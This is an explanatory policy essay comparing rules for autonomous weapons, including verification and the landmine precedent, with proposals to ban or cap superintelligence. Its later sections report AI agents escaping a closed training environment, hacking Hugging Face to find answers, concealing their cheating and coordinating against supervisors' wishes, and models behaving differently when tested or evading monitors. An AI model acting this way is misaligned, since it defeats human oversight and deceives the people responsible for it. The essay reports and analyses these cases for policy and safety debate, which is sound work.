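A treaty is more useful if members can tell whether others are complying. CSET's *AI Verification* defines verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with their treaty obligations. This is difficult for autonomous weapons because the same drone can be lawful or unlawful depending on its software. Lawfare's article notes that the same physical system could either wait for a person's command to attack or attack without one.

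An inspector could ask to read the software. Few governments would allow it, since an enemy could also learn from the code how to defeat the weapon. Shortly before the experts adopted their report, Turkey said that nothing in it should require states to share source code, according to the United Nations transcript. A government that did allow the inspection could load different software the next day. ICRAC concluded that proving a weapon has no autonomous option is "virtually impossible".

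It proposed checking attacks afterwards instead, with a tamper-proof system that can show that a human directly controlled a given attack. One such system might work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the command to attack and the exact time.
2. A sealed chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the record, which would change if anyone altered a single frame.
3. The army deposits the fingerprint with an outside body but keeps the record secret.
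4. If another state disputes the attack, the army shows the record to inspectors, who compute the fingerprint again and compare the two.

This would catch an army that edited its video after hitting a bus. It would not show whether the operator had thought about the target, though the time stamps would show if the review lasted only a few seconds. An army could also fail to deposit a record, or deny that the drone was its own. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) also favours checks after the event and draws on drone forensics, the examination of captured or crashed drones. But this requires wreckage, and an attack drone usually destroys much of its own evidence.

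A ban on possessing autonomous weapons is harder to verify than a control requirement, because inspectors would have to establish that no army was hiding a particular piece of software. A control requirement could instead oblige an army to produce evidence that a person made a decision. A ban only on using the weapons would need the same records as a strict control requirement.

Neither kind of violation is easy to see from outside. A drone that loses its radio link and steers itself into a truck its pilot has marked looks just like one that found the truck by itself. To check a middle rule, inspectors would also need the mission file, with the zone, the time limit, the target profile and the intelligence behind them. They could check a thirty-minute limit quite easily, but not whether the commander should have foreseen a wedding in the zone. A loose rule is the easiest to verify, because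 a signed order would prove compliance, but inspectors would learn almost nothing from it about how the army had used the weapon.

A ban can be useful even when verification is weak. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and no state is known to have used the weapon in war, though this is probably due more to the weapon's limited value than to the protocol's wording. Where an army badly wants a weapon and can hide it in software, a ban and a control requirement both need better evidence than anyone can collect now.

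### What the 1996 landmine rules did for the ban

Landmines are the closest precedent for replacing a control requirement with a ban. The ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a sensor sets them off without a human decision. States first tried to control them. In 1907 they required contact mines at sea to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The CCW's original 1980 protocol restricted the use of landmines, and the parties strengthened it in May 1996.

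The 1996 rules resemble the middle control rule. Armies had to fence and monitor minefields to keep civilians out, or use anti-personnel mines that switched themselves off. At least 90 per cent of those mines had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days. Governments could delay complying with parts of these rules for up to nine years. Armies could still lay mines, and the timers did not protect civilians who walked into a minefield before they ran out.

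Nineteen months later, 122 governments signed a complete ban, so a weak rule does not always prevent a stronger one. Its weakness helped here, because it convinced many governments that the CCW would never produce a ban and that they should negotiate one elsewhere. But the 1980 rules had been in place for sixteen years before that, and it is hard to see how they brought a ban any closer. The ICRC says they quickly proved insufficient, but governments were slow to replace them.

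The weak 1996 rules gave some governments a lasting argument against the 1997 treaty banning mines, and the United States has at times defended self-destructing mines as a responsible alternative. The rules also bind countries that accepted them but stayed out of the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. They still applied to Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland when those countries left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 out of fear of Russia.

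A weak rule can do more damage when it follows a strong one. In 2011 the CCW parties considered a protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions, three years after governments had agreed on a separate treaty banning nearly all cluster munitions. About 50 states objected, many of them because the protocol would have given new legitimacy to weapons they had already outlawed, and the negotiations failed.

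Governments drafting rules on autonomous weapons could reduce this risk by stating that the control requirement is a minimum and setting a date to reconsider a ban on weapons that target people. Some will resist these steps. Turkey has said that the experts' work should not be a step towards any binding instrument, which suggests that it would treat a control requirement as final.

The landmine campaign also had evidence of harm that the campaign against autonomous weapons largely lacks. By 1996 mines were killing and maiming thousands of people a year, most of them civilians, and surgeons and survivors could describe the injuries to governments. If states adopt weak rules on autonomous weapons and plan to tighten them when they fail, the evidence of failure will be people the weapons have killed. The ICRC prefers the precedents of exploding bullets and blinding lasers, which governments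 banned in 1868 and 1995, before either had many victims.

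## The same choice for advanced AI

Opponents of superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, also want to ban it before it harms anyone. By the end of 2026, politicians and developers had proposed both such a ban and the alternative of allowing more powerful AI only while people stay in control.

### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI. Developers would have to show that they could control such a system before the ban could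 end, a burden of proof like the one in Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule for weapons.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas turned the idea into a bill. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September 2026, said the aim was to stop companies building "machines humans cannot control". Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that met either definition:

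- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Despite the press release, neither definition mentions control. A system that obeyed every instruction would still be illegal if it was capable enough.

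The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). This resembles the two-tier approach to weapons. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

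Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti nevertheless considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In a November article called *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the magazine Reason objected that the bill would cover systems people already use. The bill would outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to Common Dreams, the prohibited capabilities include the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Banning precursors would let regulators act before anyone had built a superintelligence, but it also makes the law more likely to cover existing models.

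The first definition has the same problem. AI has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, but METR found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether such a system matches people across "a broad range" of tasks depends on which tasks a court looks at, and the summary lists none. The sponsors could answer that they intend to halt the most advanced existing systems anyway, at least temporarily. That answer justifies the pause better than it justifies a permanent ban with prison sentences, because developers need to know which systems such a ban covers.

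Casar has since suggested a narrower ban. Reason reported that he wanted the next Congress to prioritize banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A court applying this ban would look at what a developer had done, without having to compare a model with the human mind. But AI could take over the research gradually, from writing code to choosing experiments. Anderson and Waxman made the same objection to a ban on autonomous weapons.

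### Proposals for control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails:

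- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail contains three requirements, and a system can meet one without meeting the others. A model might do what people want in every test while nobody understands it well enough to notice a later fault. Or engineers might notice the fault but be unable to stop the system in time.

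The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also published a letter that day at Burnham's request. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A literal reading of "always" would therefore rule out building those systems for now. Burnham did not ask for that, so the principle probably means something looser. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may settle how strictly the principle applies.

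OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues that it is imperative both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

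Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right if each company decides for itself when a limit may rise, but the criticism is too harsh if an outside body decides, because developers might then have to wait years.

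### A limit that developers can get around

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this in November and published the company's own scores. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then:

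loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model might get this down to 4.

A cap on perplexity would forbid developers from going below an agreed number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR that gives one reason to prefer this to a cap on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers, and a cap on computing power would miss those gains.

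Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems and writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

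Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could avoid the limit with almost no drawback by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would presumably predict ordinary text badly, since the letter sometimes appears there. They still think a cap would do some good, and that it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

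The third drawback is that a cap could make AI harder to control, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap could slow progress, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, progress that would otherwise take 12 months would take at most about 23 under a cap, or between 16 and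 34 across the interval. Progress could be faster than this, because companies would have more reason to improve the later stages of training. An extra 11 months would be useful to safety researchers, but it is a much shorter delay than a ban would impose.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". Casar would ban recursive self-improvement outright, so the two disagree about whether oversight is enough.

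Anthropic has adopted a modest form of oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Two weeks is a short time to study a system that can do days of skilled work in one go. Amodei had also delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

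### How the case compares with weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons had to deal with equipment that armies already owned. Superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, so a ban on it would not require anyone to scrap existing systems. In that respect it is more like the blinding laser, but states knew what they were giving up when they banned that weapon. Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do for medicine or for a country's military, and OpenAI cites both as reasons to keep building smarter AI. If Congress adopted Sanders and Casar's first definition, the problem of existing equipment would also return, as a dispute over the models on sale today.

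Far fewer organisations would have to agree on advanced AI than on autonomous weapons. A small company can build an armed drone, but only a few developers, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models. Some of their leaders say they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too, according to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such promises commit the leaders to nothing until somebody can check what the others are doing. But if the leaders mean them, each would rather slow down together than race, and the main task is verification. Verification would not resolve Russia's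 objection to a weapons treaty, because Russia does not want one even if everybody else complies.

The American bill would bind developers in the United States and direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Burnham's compact would have to get through the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China and, like the Geneva talks, works by consensus. Cappelletti reported in September that President Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight of AI. Such a forum could most easily agree on a sentence saying that humans must keep control, as the Geneva talks did with "control and human judgement".

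Both cases raise the problem of whether anyone can test for control. In Geneva, the experts' draft at least included measurable limits on time, area and the number of attacks, though some were later dropped. For advanced AI, the best-developed metric is perplexity, but it measures a model's ability and can't show whether the model is under control. OpenAI's condition that people can still monitor the models does concern control, but OpenAI has not proposed a number for it. Kaplan's suggestion of measuring how well a model evades monitoring comes closer, because evaluators could hide forbidden tasks in a test and count how many a monitor catches. A low count would show that control is inadequate, but a high count would be weaker evidence that it is adequate, because the test covers only the evasions that the evaluators thought of.

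If people lose control of a drone swarm, it can kill everyone in a market, but its batteries will run out and the army can ground the remaining drones. Victims' relatives may at least be able to hold a state responsible. An advanced AI system that escaped might copy itself to other computers and keep working. Some people in the industry fear much worse harm, for which no court could compensate anyone. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, told the Associated Press in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

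This is the best argument for a ban on superintelligence, and it is stronger than the same argument for banning weapons. Governments could tighten weak rules on drones after they failed, as they did with landmines, but they could not tighten rules on superintelligence after a failure that nobody survived or could reverse. Opponents of a ban can reply that smaller failures will probably come first and give people time to react. Some smaller failures have already happened, and OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. It is much less certain that all developers would react in the same way with competitors close behind.

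### A system that acts against its instructions

The comparison with weapons fails because advanced AI might deliberately disobey. A commander who launches a drone wants it to hit the right target, and so do its engineers. When a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003, it did so by mistake. All the accounts of meaningful human control were written for machines that may be unpredictable or badly understood but do not work to defeat their supervisors.

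In announcing the bill, Sanders cited an incident that occurred during a safety exercise. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their human supervisors had asked of them.

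The agents were still trying to complete the task people had given them, so their behaviour fell short of a revolt. Kaplan's point about faulty training environments suggests that developers can prevent some of this behaviour by fixing the training, as engineers would fix a weapon that kept misfiring. But the agents' concealment undermines several of the safeguards that work for weapons.

Limits on area and time are the most dependable of these, because a drone with an empty battery cannot keep flying, whatever its software does. The equivalent for an AI model is a closed computer environment, and the OpenAI agents got out of theirs. Realistic trials can reveal how often a targeting system confuses lorries with tanks, because it makes the same errors whether or not anyone is watching. Testing is less reliable for a model that can recognise a test, since it may behave well until the test is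 over. Reviewers who catch half of a machine's ordinary errors may also catch far fewer of those it has tried to hide, which are likely to include the most serious.

The wolf-and-husky program failed the Delft philosophers' tracking condition because it had learned the wrong feature, a fault that better training pictures could correct. The OpenAI agents had apparently registered what their supervisors wanted and acted against it, so more information about human wishes would not have been enough. Developers would have to change how the models use that information, and according to the AI Security Institute's letter, nobody can yet prove that the methods for doing so will work on stronger systems.
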